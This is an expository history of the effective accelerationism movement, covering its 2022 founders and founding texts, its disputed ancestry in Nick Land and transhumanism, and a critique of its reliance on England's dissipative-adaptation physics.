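# The origins of effective accelerationism: from its 2022 founding texts back to Nick Land, the Extropians and transhumanism

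## What is effective accelerationism, and which ancestors are claimed for it?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement whose members want technology, above all artificial intelligence, to develop as fast as open competition allows. A few pseudonymous Twitter users launched it in May 2022. In December 2023, Forbes identified the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then investors such as Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm a16z, had added "e/acc" to their social-media profiles. The name combines effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, with accelerationism, a family of views holding that people should speed up capitalism and technology instead of resisting them.

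### What the movement holds

Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a point-form document from July 2022, is an early statement of the doctrine. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, which proposes that matter driven by an energy source tends to settle into forms that absorb and release energy well. Beff sees life as one such form and intelligence as the same adaptation on a shorter timescale. On this view, capitalism is also an intelligence, which works at the scale of a civilisation by moving resources towards the firms and groups that use them well.

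Beff wants people to help this process along. He calls its far limit the "technocapital singularity". Technocapital means technology and markets seen as one self-reinforcing process. The minds that reach the limit need not be human. Beff counts himself among the "post-humanists", by which he means people who expect intelligence and consciousness to pass to non-biological successors.

The movement's politics follow from Beff's claim that a civilisation is too complex for anyone to steer from the top, and that regulators who try will suppress the variety that adaptation depends on. He would therefore let markets find the uses of a new technology. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the movement, writes in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that most accelerationists are libertarians who favour open-source AI because they think many good systems are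 the best defence against a dangerous one.

The people e/acc opposes mostly want to slow AI down. Its members call them "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers". Many belong to EA or to AI safety, the research field concerned with preventing catastrophe from AI. They fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, could destroy humanity. Verdon, quoted by Torres, puts the chance of that at "zero or near zero".

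Fear of world government and a global panopticon also played a part. Another founder, known as bayeslord, recalled his alarm at a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the fragility of civilisation, which he read as a case for both. He thought that people with money and influence over AI policy were moving towards the same position. He said this in a live audio discussion with Andreessen, which survives as a rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

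### Why the ancestry is in dispute

The founders left a thin record. Bayeslord described conversations at three or four in the morning before an audience of perhaps five to twenty people. The group put "a joke label" on beliefs that, he thought, many people already held. They then published principles without much supporting argument, because they were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals to every critic. He said they had not planned this as a tactic, but that the resulting low "legibility" gave opponents less to attack. It also left historians with less evidence, since a bare list of principles seldom includes citations. Beff's launch tweet, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, jokingly described e/acc as a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", a description that identifies a milieu but no book or teacher.

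Other writers disagree about the movement's ancestry. Breland, in *merchants of death*, a 2024 article for the magazine Mother Jones, traced it to the British philosopher Nick Land, but noted that its current proponents keep their distance from him. Torres instead groups e/acc with transhumanism and its offshoots. Giulio Prisco, a futurist who took part in the older transhumanist discussions, welcomed it as a continuation of them in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a post on a blog about accelerationist thought, dismisses the movement as a "rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism", which would make its philosophical ancestry largely superficial.

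Tracing e/acc to Land or to transhumanism is often a way of accusing it of something. Land is a far-right thinker, and Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that transhumanism and related ideologies grew out of twentieth-century eugenics. The evidence that both accusers and founders give for their accounts therefore deserves close scrutiny.

### The line through Nick Land

This line begins with *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path might be to push the market's dissolving force further rather than withdraw from it. In the 1990s the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a collective at Warwick University around Sadie Plant and Nick Land, combined this idea with computing, cyberpunk fiction and rave music. Its members also coined "hyperstition" for a fiction that helps to make itself real.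 Land came to see capitalism as an artificial intelligence that was assembling itself out of human material and would leave humanity behind.

The New Yorker's profile of Land, which the site Kritik Bakış reposted as *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), traces the later history of these ideas. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" for them in 2008. Left-wing writers took them up in the hope that technology would move society beyond capitalism. Neo-Nazis later used the word for terrorism meant to hasten social collapse. Land moved to Shanghai, and his politics shifted sharply to the right. His 2012 essay "The Dark Enlightenment" provided a philosophy for neo-reaction, an online movement against democracy.

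The word "accelerationism" therefore covers programmes that contradict each other. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, defines it as a movement that embraces technology to "punch through to a postcapitalist future". E/acc does not fit this definition, because its founders want capitalism to continue and grow. If e/acc descends from any form of accelerationism, it is Land's version rather than the left-wing one.

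### The line through transhumanism

The other line starts with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan writes that transhumanists hope for things like indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, and John von Neumann's mathematical ability.

Several currents branched off from it or grew up beside it:

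- Extropianism, a libertarian transhumanism, began in California in the late 1980s. Its adherents coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy and trusted free markets to deliver longer lives, machine intelligence and settlements in space.
- Singularitarianism is the view that smarter-than-human intelligence is coming and that people should deliberately bring it about.
- Cosmism holds that intelligence should spread through the universe and reshape it. An older Russian form exists alongside a modern transhumanist one.
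- Rationalism here means the online community around the website LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose members try to reason better and worry a good deal about AI. It has nothing to do with the philosophical doctrine of the same name.
- Effective altruism took shape around 2009 with a focus on global poverty. Many of its leading figures and funders later turned to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

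The initials of these currents, in order from transhumanism to longtermism, spell TESCREAL. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym to argue that the currents form one connected bundle, a claim that Brennan and others reject. The *TESCREAL* page of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, dates the coinage to 2023. In June of that year, Torres's essay *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, still described the paper behind the term as unpublished.

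E/acc is about a year older than the label "TESCREAL", so its founders could not have used that label to describe their ancestry in 2022. They could have named the separate movements it covers, most of which were decades old. Beff did name transhumanism in his July 2022 notes, but only to set e/acc apart from it, writing that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Early the next year, however, he said that as a physicist he had had a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent". His remarks are therefore mixed evidence on whether e/acc descends from transhumanism.

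### A short timeline

| Date | Event | Line |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Julian Huxley's essay "Transhumanism" popularises the word | Transhumanist |
| 1972 | Deleuze and Guattari publish *Anti-Oedipus* | Land |
| Late 1980s | Extropianism begins in California | Transhumanist |
| 1994 | Land gives his talk "Meltdown" at Warwick | Land |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed AI up | Transhumanist |
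| 2008 | Noys coins "accelerationism" | Land |
| About 2009 | Effective altruism forms | Transhumanist |
| 2012 | Land publishes "The Dark Enlightenment" | Land |
| 2017 | The word "longtermism" appears | Transhumanist |
| May 2022 | Beff Jezos and others launch e/acc | e/acc |
| July 2022 | Beff publishes his notes on principles and tenets | e/acc |
| 2023 | Gebru and Torres coin "TESCREAL" | Critics |
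| October 2023 | Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" | e/acc's backers |
| December 2023 | Forbes identifies Beff Jezos as Verdon | e/acc |
| April 2024 | The journal First Monday publishes Gebru and Torres's paper | Critics |
| November 2025 | Noys writes that the passions of the accelerationist moment have faded | Land |
| Early 2026 | Land speaks to about a hundred people at a San Francisco mansion | Land |

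### Four kinds of evidence

Dates can rule out a claimed ancestor of effective accelerationism, but an early date alone is not enough to establish descent. There are four kinds of evidence for descent, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The most direct link is a founder naming a source. In a footnote to the July 2022 notes, Beff remarks that the view of capitalism as a form of intelligence "was also something that Nick Land would emphasize". This grants that Land held the idea without quite saying that Beff got it from him. Beff is plainer about England, and sends readers to England's work for the physics. Such statements can mislead, because people forget their sources, flatter the respectable ones and keep quiet about the embarrassing ones. For the same reason, silence about Land proves little either way. What a founder wrote in 2022, before journalists were asking, probably deserves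 more trust than what he said in interviews afterwards.

Shared wording can be evidence of an unacknowledged connection if the phrase is unusual enough. Land opened "Meltdown" with the words "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". Twenty-eight years later "technocapital singularity" appeared in Beff's notes, and it is very hard to believe that two people coined it independently. Beff introduces it as something people often call the limit of the process, so he may have picked it up from Twitter rather than from Land's own writing. The two also use the phrase differently. Land was describing a runaway process that breaks up social order, while Beff means an outcome that deserves faith. The name of Verdon's AI company, Extropic, may also indicate a connection to the Extropians.

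Personal contact covers friendships, shared workplaces, mailing lists and correspondence. It shows that someone had the chance to learn an idea, not that he learned it there, and it counts only if it came early enough. Land's San Francisco appearance drew a crowd that included employees of AI companies, but it took place more than three years after the founding texts and cannot have shaped them. The same caution applies to later admirers such as Andreessen. He lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, according to Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, but that is evidence about Andreessen, not about the founding texts. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in November 2023, made a strong claim of contact between EA and e/acc when he said that they "are mostly the same people". Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) quotes the remark via Business Insider,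 but it is one man's impression and includes no names.

The weakest evidence of influence is mere resemblance, where two groups hold similar views but no known citation, distinctive phrase or acquaintance connects them. Similar views can have many other causes. Programmers who read science fiction, distrust regulators and work near venture capital might well come to favour free markets, space settlement and machine minds without reading an Extropian essay. Bayeslord's own account, that the group merely labelled beliefs already circulating, fits that explanation.

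One way to put this more exactly is to ask how probable a similarity would be if e/acc did descend from the older current, and how probable it would be if it did not. The evidence is worth as much as the ratio between the two:

P(similarity | descent) / P(similarity | no descent)

The bottom figure for "technocapital singularity" is close to zero, so the ratio is large. Enthusiasm for settling space is likely in almost any circle of technological optimists, whatever they have read, so its ratio is near one and it provides little evidence of influence. More similarities of this kind add less evidence than they seem to, because these views tend to occur together. Someone who hopes for machine minds in space will usually like abundant energy too.

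Resemblance also does not show which movement descended from which. Torres finds that e/acc and longtermism agree on spreading through space, capturing far more energy and preserving the "light of consciousness". They could agree because e/acc grew out of longtermism or because both took these ideas from older transhumanists. Prisco's testimony is better evidence than an outsider's comparison, since he remembers the Extropian mailing lists and recognises their topics in e/acc. But he reports only a likeness, and does not say that Beff or bayeslord ever read the lists.

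Beff's notes name England, whose work has no part in the CCRU's story, as the source of their physics. The notes still cover strikingly similar subjects to the CCRU's, moving from thermodynamics through evolution to markets. According to the New Yorker profile, the CCRU's members regarded computing as the hidden system beneath genetics, market economics and thermodynamics. The similarity alone might mislead a reader into thinking that Beff inherited the scheme from the Warwick group.

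## Who started e/acc, and how?

Four pseudonymous Twitter users helped found e/acc: Beff Jezos (then @BasedBeff), bayeslord, swarthy (@zestular) and creatine_cycle. They talked in Twitter Spaces, live audio rooms that any user could open and others could join. They went from a joking exchange of tweets at the end of May 2022 to a list of principles on 10 July. By spring 2023 only Beff and bayeslord were still speaking for the movement.

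### From talk to a name

The conversations that led to e/acc began before it had a name. In a diyhpl.us transcript of a Space, dated 3 March 2023, bayeslord recalled discussing Bostrom's paper with Beff "back last January", probably meaning January 2022, and said the group took "a month or two" to set out what they believed. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, Verdon similarly described reacting to a wave of pessimism about technology in late 2021 and early 2022.

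Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, preserves the tweets that named the movement in its entry *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. Creatine_cycle tweeted, "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys, nbd" (no big deal), and tagged the other three. Swarthy replied with the name, first as "e/acc" and then in full. The reply is timestamped 12:12 a.m. on 31 May 2022, but Twitter displays times in the viewer's time zone, so it may still have been the evening of 30 May in California. Nine months later Beff told the Space that he thought "Zesty" had chosen the name. He sounded unsure, but the tweet supports his account.

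Swarthy also published a post on Substack, an email newsletter platform, on 31 May that defined e/acc in ten numbered points. He placed tweets by Elon Musk, bayeslord and Beff among the points. Bayeslord's tweet, which argued that nobody could stop the technology, was from 30 May, about when the name appeared. Beff's was from 31 May, and in it he told another user that "at least in our conversation, we focused on post-humanist angles". This is good evidence for the founders' later story that the philosophy came out of talk among friends, because Beff mentioned the conversation within a day or so of the name appearing, before anyone was asking for an origin story.

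Beff made his own announcement at almost the same moment. The New Atlantis dates his tweet "Introducing effective accelerationism" to May 2022, which leaves only a day or so between the naming and the end of the month. On 1 June he added that e/acc is what happens "when ML engineers have had enough" of technocrats who want to be the gatekeepers of AI. (ML is machine learning.)

The first reactions were mostly puzzled or hostile. Several users asked what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword, and Gebru called the founders "absolutely bonkers". Beff later admitted that the announcement had been a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious post. Growth was slow at first. A mock design for an e/acc flag tweeted on 19 June 2022 had only 211 likes when Know Your Meme recorded it about ten months later. But in March 2023, the musician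 Grimes drew more than 760,000 views with a tweet urging the movement to support AI safety research as well.

### One newsletter or two posts?

The e/acc newsletter post from May 2022 has one byline, swarthy's, and the Internet Archive captured it at swarthy's Substack address on 2 June 2022, two days after it appeared. Later histories often trace e/acc to a single newsletter that all four accounts published that month, but the surviving pages do not support this.

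The July text, "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets", came out on Beff's Substack. A bibliographic record of the newsletter lists Beff and bayeslord as its authors and dates it 10 July. They describe it as quick notes that followed "several of our public and private conversations". At the end, they refer readers to "the original post by Swarthy" and to recent posts by bayeslord. Within six weeks of the first post, then, two of the four founders were crediting it to a third.

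Verdon's later account makes the first post sound more like a group effort. In an interview from about June 2026 on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he said that after a long Space, he, bayeslord and "some other folks" decided to write down some notes, which became the original blog post. He said that he and bayeslord then wrote what he described as a proper manifesto.

He went further in another recording, AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, which survives as a machine transcript. In it, he said the first post was on "my original substack". The next few words are garbled, but he may have been saying that he had lost access to it. Beff may have had an earlier Substack with a copy of the post or some other early text. But his own notes from July 2022 credit swarthy, and they are better evidence than a garbled later remark because he wrote them when the events were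 recent and there was little fame to claim.

Most likely, the group talked, swarthy wrote up the result under his own name with some of the others' tweets, and Beff and bayeslord followed with a longer statement in July. The story of four authors may have started when someone combined swarthy's post with creatine_cycle's tweet, which names all four accounts. The others may well have suggested some of the ten points, but the byline doesn't show whether they did.

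Tracing e/acc's ancestry depends partly on who wrote what. Land's phrase "technocapital singularity" appears in swarthy's post six weeks before it appears in the July notes. Beff and bayeslord could have taken it from swarthy, so nothing Verdon says about his own reading can show where the movement first got it. The July notes also don't always show what both Beff and bayeslord believed. They describe "Parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)" as post-humanists, which leaves bayeslord's view open.

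### The four founders

**Beff Jezos** is Guillaume Verdon, the only one of the four with a public biography. Verdon trained in theoretical physics and worked on black holes and quantum cosmology. He then moved to quantum machine learning, the use of quantum computers to run machine-learning methods, and earned a doctorate in it. He worked at Google and at X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that after about eight years in quantum computing he decided he had been studying the wrong scales. He had studied the very small in quantum mechanics and the very large in cosmology, but living things exist in between, where he thought thermodynamics mattered most.

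This idea led to both a company and a philosophy. Verdon left his job, moved back in with his parents, sold his car and bought "about 100K of GPUs", the processors that run most AI. The company became Extropic, which is developing a new kind of chip for AI models and had received about $14 million in seed funding, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). He remembers writing the July notes during his last two weeks of holiday before the company took over his life. The notes begin with thermodynamics, and Verdon has spoken of a "synergy" between his two identities, with the same physics guiding the design of his machines and his view of society.

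**Bayeslord**, whose name plays on Bayesian statistics, is still known only by his pseudonym. Fridman asked Verdon whether he was also bayeslord, and Verdon said no. Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), a podcast episode from 11 March, billed bayeslord and Beff as the movement's "anonymous founders" and left out the other two. Bayeslord kept speaking for e/acc after Verdon lost his anonymity, and in February 2024 he appeared as "e/acc founder" in Upstream's *Bayeslord and Nadia Asparouhova on Effective Accelerationism* (2024). He also wrote "The Ethos of the Divine Age" for the online publication Pirate Wires, an article that Moment of Zen's *What does E/acc stand for?* recommended to listeners.

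Swarthy has perhaps the best claim to be the founder, since he supplied both the name and the first text. But he was absent from the March 2023 Space in which the others first told Andreessen how e/acc began. One speaker there said he was "lost to the wind", and bayeslord explained that he was taking a break from Twitter. The podcasts that followed also presented the movement without him.

**Creatine_cycle** used the display name "jayden", followed by "SF 05/18 - 06/04". These were apparently the dates of a visit to San Francisco, so "the boys" may have met in person as well as online. Apart from the tweet about inventing a philosophy, there is almost no trace of what this account contributed. Its owner may have been a full partner in the conversations or a friend who happened to be there that night.

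### Was it a joke or a design?

Beff and bayeslord gave their fullest early account in the March 2023 Space. Beff said that effective altruism was popular and that they "decided to troll them a bit", which explains the word "effective". When bayeslord made his remark about a "joke label", he also said he knew that "accelerationism" was a controversial word, particularly on the left. Both insisted that the beliefs behind the label were serious.

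Bayeslord thought the joke had survived because the doctrine was hard to read, which "helped minimize the attack surface area". In computer security, an attack surface is all the points where an intruder can try to get into a system. He thought sympathisers would still recognise the ideas and could acknowledge one another on Twitter. He implied that if the doctrine had been easier to read, the movement might have ended soon after it began.

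The theory is plausible, but bayeslord was explaining a success after the fact, and plenty of vague ideologies on Twitter presumably attracted neither attackers nor followers. Nadia Asparouhova observes in The New Atlantis that the lack of clarity about what e/acc wanted also made it tempting to dismiss. A simpler explanation for the movement's growth is that ChatGPT came out in late 2022, between the founding posts and the Space, and many people suddenly had opinions about how fast AI should go. A movement already arguing for speed would have gained from this however it wrote its principles.

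The two founders gave different accounts of how much of it they had planned. Bayeslord said that the obscurity was unintentional and that the label's spread surprised them. Beff told the same audience that e/acc "was designed as a memetic warfare weapon of positivity", meaning a set of ideas built to spread and to drive out gloomier ones. He said he started with the behaviour he wanted, which was building technology faster, and worked backwards to a culture that would produce it.

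They may have been talking about different things, since a person can plan to spread optimism without planning to be obscure. But the tweets of May 2022 fit bayeslord's version better. People following a plan would probably have chosen a name before announcing that they had invented a philosophy.

Beff also gave more personal reasons. As a physicist he had brooded on the eventual heat death of the universe, and he said that understanding the forces behind life had pulled him out of nihilism. He said that talented friends had become depressed about AI after reading LessWrong and Yudkowsky, and that he had heard of suicides. He also said that e/acc began among gifted engineers at big technology companies who felt "crushed by top-down bureaucracy". That last reason has the best support, because his tweet of 1 June 2022 already described e/acc as a revolt of engineers against would-be controllers.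 The others may be just as true, but he gave them in 2023, when he had a movement to promote.

### How Forbes identified Verdon

In early December 2023, Emily Baker-White's Forbes article "Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?" identified Verdon as the person behind the account. Fortune (2023) noted later that month that few people had previously known the account belonged to the founder of Extropic. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver had compared Verdon's voice with Beff's for Forbes and found a match. The public Spaces in which e/acc took shape helped to expose him, because he had spoken in them for hours as Beff and had also given talks under his own name.

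Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the journalists had also used company filings with the US securities regulator and his private Facebook account. By his account, the first reporter to contact him had incomplete information, but colleagues at the magazine then pooled their notes. They contacted his investors, who warned him that the story was coming. He decided to announce that he was Beff Jezos before it came out, "because they had me cornered". His admission confirms the identification independently of the voice analysis.

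Forbes defended the article as being in the public interest. Verdon understood this to mean that he had just passed 50,000 followers, and asked where such a line should fall. He argued that anonymous accounts help to keep powerful people in check. Executives at AI companies cared what his community thought of their moves, he said, and now they knew where to apply pressure to silence him. Within days he was giving his side in Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), with bayeslord among the other guests. ("Doxxing" means revealing private information about someone, in this case a name.)

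Verdon's financial interest was a stronger reason to name him than his follower count, which would be a weak reason to name anybody. As Beff, he campaigned against restrictions on AI while running an investor-backed company that stood to make money from AI's growth, and readers of the account could not take that interest into consideration. The interest does not refute his arguments, and he seems to have held his views before there was much money in them. But an anonymous lobbyist for an industry is in a different position from an anonymous critic of one, and Beff was to some extent both.

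Verdon has given much the same reasons over time for wanting a pseudonym. In 2023 he said he had started the account to relieve the pressure of having to answer for every remark. Employees at X could not discuss their work even with other Google staff, and he came to feel that limits on his speech were limiting his thoughts. He also wanted people to judge his ideas separately from his career. On Manifold in 2026 he added that he had felt watched at work and isolated during the pandemic. He chose the name Beff Jezos, which he called "perfect cover", partly so that people would associate him with Amazon and not with Google.

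Verdon was franker about the persona in 2026. He thought social-media algorithms rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, so opinion on any subject tended to gather at two extremes. AI safety already held one extreme in the Bay Area, so he took up the other through an "instrumental character", Beff, whose manner he did not want to match his own. Careful posts took a long time to write and found few readers, while he could send a hundred short ones in a day. He denied that this was mere play-acting, but by his own account Beff's tweets overstate what he thinks, so they are not a straightforward record of his beliefs.

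### What the pseudonyms did

Pseudonyms made the movement possible, since at least one founder had an employer that expected silence. They also suited its tone, because an account jokingly named after Jeff Bezos could post half-formed ideas and see which caught on, while a Google physicist presenting a new philosophy under his own name would have had to defend it. Pseudonyms also made it hard for outsiders to tell how many people were involved or what they did for a living.

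The ancestry of e/acc is hard to trace because Verdon is the only one of its four founders whose background a historian can research as they would any named author's, through teachers, old blog posts, conference talks and friends. He worked mostly in physics departments and quantum-computing laboratories. His interviews have become the main source for how e/acc began, and Fridman introduced him as the movement's creator. An account of its origins that relies on him will naturally emphasize thermodynamics and include little about what the other three were reading.

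What Swarthy had read matters most because he wrote first. He may have studied Land for years or only recently picked up a few phrases from Twitter. His post uses "deterritorialisation", a term from Deleuze and Guattari, which suggests he had at least some contact with accelerationist writing, directly or at second hand. Nobody appears to have interviewed him about this, so the best evidence of what he knew is the ten points he published on 31 May 2022.

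## What did the founding texts argue?

Swarthy and Beff both concluded that people should hasten the technocapital singularity, but they argued for it differently. Swarthy's post of 31 May 2022 started from a value, the survival of consciousness, while the notes that Beff published with bayeslord six weeks later started from thermodynamics and tried to derive the movement's politics from it.

### Swarthy's ten points

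Swarthy's first point was that humanity's "overarching goal" is "to preserve the light of consciousness". Below it he placed a 2018 tweet in which Elon Musk gave that as the reason for settling other planets. His second and third points were that technology and market forces are growing in power and that nobody can stop them. In the tweet that followed, Bayeslord admitted to being "a bit apprehensive" but thought that "the train isn't slowing down".

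Know Your Meme's copy of the post lacks points 4 and 5. In point 6, swarthy warned that more powerful technology makes it easier to wipe out every conscious being in this part of the universe, but added that trying to stall progress "isn't risk free" either. Point 7 was that rapid change makes society less stable and spreads "mind viruses". Point 8 was that whoever first controls the "hyper-parameters" of AI and technocapital will have immense power over the future of consciousness. (In machine learning, a hyperparameter is a setting that engineers choose before training begins.) Point 9, written in capitals, was that humans have agency right now and can affect when the turning point comes. In point 10, swarthy defined e/acc as ideas and practices that "seek to maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity" and so let new forms of consciousness flourish. He also included some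 of Land's sentences about accelerationism.

The third point seems to conflict with the ninth and tenth. If nobody can stop technocapital, it is odd to talk of maximising the probability of where it leads. Swarthy probably meant that the growth is certain but a good outcome is not, because a catastrophe could come first. If so, he was surprisingly close to the AI-safety researchers whom e/acc opposes. He shared their fear of extinction, their worry about who controls AI and their concern for the very long run, but he preferred speed as the remedy. To justify that preference, he needed to show that delay is more dangerous than haste, and the surviving points include no estimate of either danger.

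### From driven matter to capitalism

The last item in swarthy's post, a tweet by Beff, pointed to a different foundation. Beff wrote there of a "fractal optimization algorithm" that had created life, intelligence and every organisation. In the July notes, Beff laid this out as a chain of claims:

1. Matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. (Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside.)
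2. Life makes copies of itself because more copies use up free energy faster. Evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
3. Intelligence lets living things recognise useful patterns within a lifetime. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale, much as water turns to ice at a certain temperature.
4. Firms, states and other groups are "meta-organisms", which compete for resources. Under capitalism, resources typically go to the groups that are useful to the "meta-meta-organism", civilisation.
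5. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence, and people should help the whole process to accelerate.

Only the first two claims are about physics, and even if true, they would not establish the others. Beff posits that consciousness arrives with scale but offers no evidence for it. The fourth claim depends heavily on the word "typically", because a company that drains a shared oil field or poisons a river can attract plenty of capital while leaving civilisation worse off. Markets do, in a sense, solve problems that no participant understands, since prices gather scattered information, but this does not guarantee that they solve the ones civilisation most needs solved.

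### The theorems behind the physics

Beff writes that dissipative adaptation derives from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No theorem has that name, and the phrase combines the names of the Jarzynski equality, the Crooks fluctuation theorem and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem.

Chris Jarzynski published his equality in 1997. It applies to a small system in contact with surroundings at temperature T. Suppose that an experimenter stretches a single molecule, measures the work W that this takes, and repeats the experiment many times. The answer varies because the surrounding molecules jostle the system. Jarzynski showed that

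⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩ = e^(−ΔF/kT)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, ΔF is the difference in free energy between the two conditions at equilibrium, and the angle brackets mean an average over all repetitions.

Gavin Crooks's theorem of 1999 compares a process with the same process run backwards, given where each of them starts:

P(forward path) / P(reversed path) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat that the forward path releases into the surroundings. If Q is 10 kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

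A hypothetical case shows how the two results fit together. The free energy ends where it began, the push looks the same in reverse, and each push either takes 1 kT of work or gives 1 kT back. The Jarzynski equality then holds only if about 73% of pushes take work and 27% return it. The ratio between those percentages is e, as Crooks's theorem requires. The average push takes 0.46 kT, so the second law of thermodynamics holds on average, though not for the pushes that return work. Physicists have confirmed both results in experiments, according to a letter in the science review Inference.

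The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is older and covers systems close to equilibrium. It relates how a system fluctuates on its own to how it responds to a push. For example, the water molecules that make a pollen grain wander also slow it down when it is pushed. Physicists can derive this theorem from Crooks's as a special case, so Beff's label combines two closely related theorems, which is a minor problem on its own.

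His inference from the theorems is a more serious problem. Crooks's theorem compares a path with its own reverse, while Beff compares different futures with each other. A process that releases a lot of heat is hard to undo, but it may still be unlikely to happen. For example, a petrol tank explosion practically never runs backwards, yet most petrol tanks do not explode.

### What a copy costs

England first applied this kind of reasoning to living things in a study of self-replication. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, compared the chance that one bacterium becomes two with the minuscule chance that the new cell falls back into the food it came from. In the version he published in 2013, he derived a general limit:

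Q/kT + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Q is the heat released in making one copy, and Δs is the change in the system's internal entropy, in units of k. The growth rate per replicator is g, and δ is the rate at which a copy reverts to its raw materials. If replicators grow 100 times as fast as they revert, the right-hand side is ln 100, or about 4.6. If making a copy also lowers the internal entropy by 2 units, it must release at least 6.6 kT of heat. If replicators grow 1,000 times as fast as they revert, the right-hand side rises only to about 6.9.

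This is only a minimum, so it does not show that the universe favours whatever dissipates the most heat. Two replicators could both grow 100 times as fast as they revert, while one releases 10 kT of heat per copy and the other 10,000 kT. Both would satisfy the inequality, but it does not imply that the second will outgrow the first, because the second may waste the extra heat. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), which rederived England's relation and treated it as serious physics, says only that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster.

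England's own examples do not show heavy dissipation to be an advantage. He estimated that an *E. coli* bacterium dividing every 20 minutes gives off less than three times the minimum heat, and he found this efficiency remarkable. Beff could reply that an efficient cell leaves more descendants, so the colony as a whole burns more fuel. But then the extra dissipation would be a result of the cell's success at reproducing, not its cause.

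England also considered an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour. He calculated that this must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts far longer than RNA, so it would have to release at least 16 to copy itself at the same speed. The reaction cannot supply that much, so the need for more dissipation rules out a DNA replicator in this case.

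More recently, Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, has argued that the formula does not limit growth and decay rates at all. The δ in it refers to a copy turning back into exactly the ingredients it came from, and organisms do not die that way. Suppose that they did, and that each member of a population grew and reverted at a fixed rate. In a population of n replicators, the minimum entropy produced per copy would then be

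ln(g/δ) + ln n

The second term rises without limit as the population grows, so no finite amount of dissipation could satisfy the inequality for every n. Kolchinsky concludes that such replicators cannot exist.

Real organisms decay into other things, and their death rate has no fixed relation to the thermodynamics of replication. For *E. coli*, which die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, the formula gives a minimum entropy production of 7.6. England had estimated the actual figure at 3.3 × 10¹¹, some 50 billion times as much. The limit is too loose to have practical meaning for a bacterium, since one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases more than twice 7.6 kT. Kolchinsky uses the same theoretical framework as England and objects only to this application of it, so the criticism does not affect the Jarzynski and Crooks results.

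### Does matter drift towards dissipation?

Beff's argument depends more on England's other idea, dissipative adaptation, which is about matter that an outside force keeps driving. For this idea, the notes cite England's *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), which stresses that its argument makes no reference to self-replication or natural selection. Beff nevertheless describes dissipative adaptation as serving the "preservation and replication" of matter. He seems to have merged England's two projects.

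*Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (England, 2015) explains how energy from the drive carries particles over barriers that random jostling would seldom get them across. If the energy then escapes as heat, it can't carry them back. Lasting changes therefore tend to be those that happened while the system was absorbing and shedding a lot of energy, and the resulting arrangement can look well adapted to the drive.

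A central assumption of this argument is that a vast number of different arrangements are about equally easy to reach. England called this a "speculative hypothesis". He also warned that dissipation need not increase over time, because sometimes the most likely outcome is "a pile of broken shards". Neither caution appears in Beff's notes.

The most thorough critique of e/acc's use of this physics is an essay on LessWrong, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*. Its author finds no mistake in England's derivation but points out that four things decide which of two end states is likelier:

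- how close each state is to thermal equilibrium;
- how easily each could turn back into the starting state, which depends on how complicated the route is;
- how much work the system dissipates on the way, on average;
- how consistent that dissipation is from one route to another.

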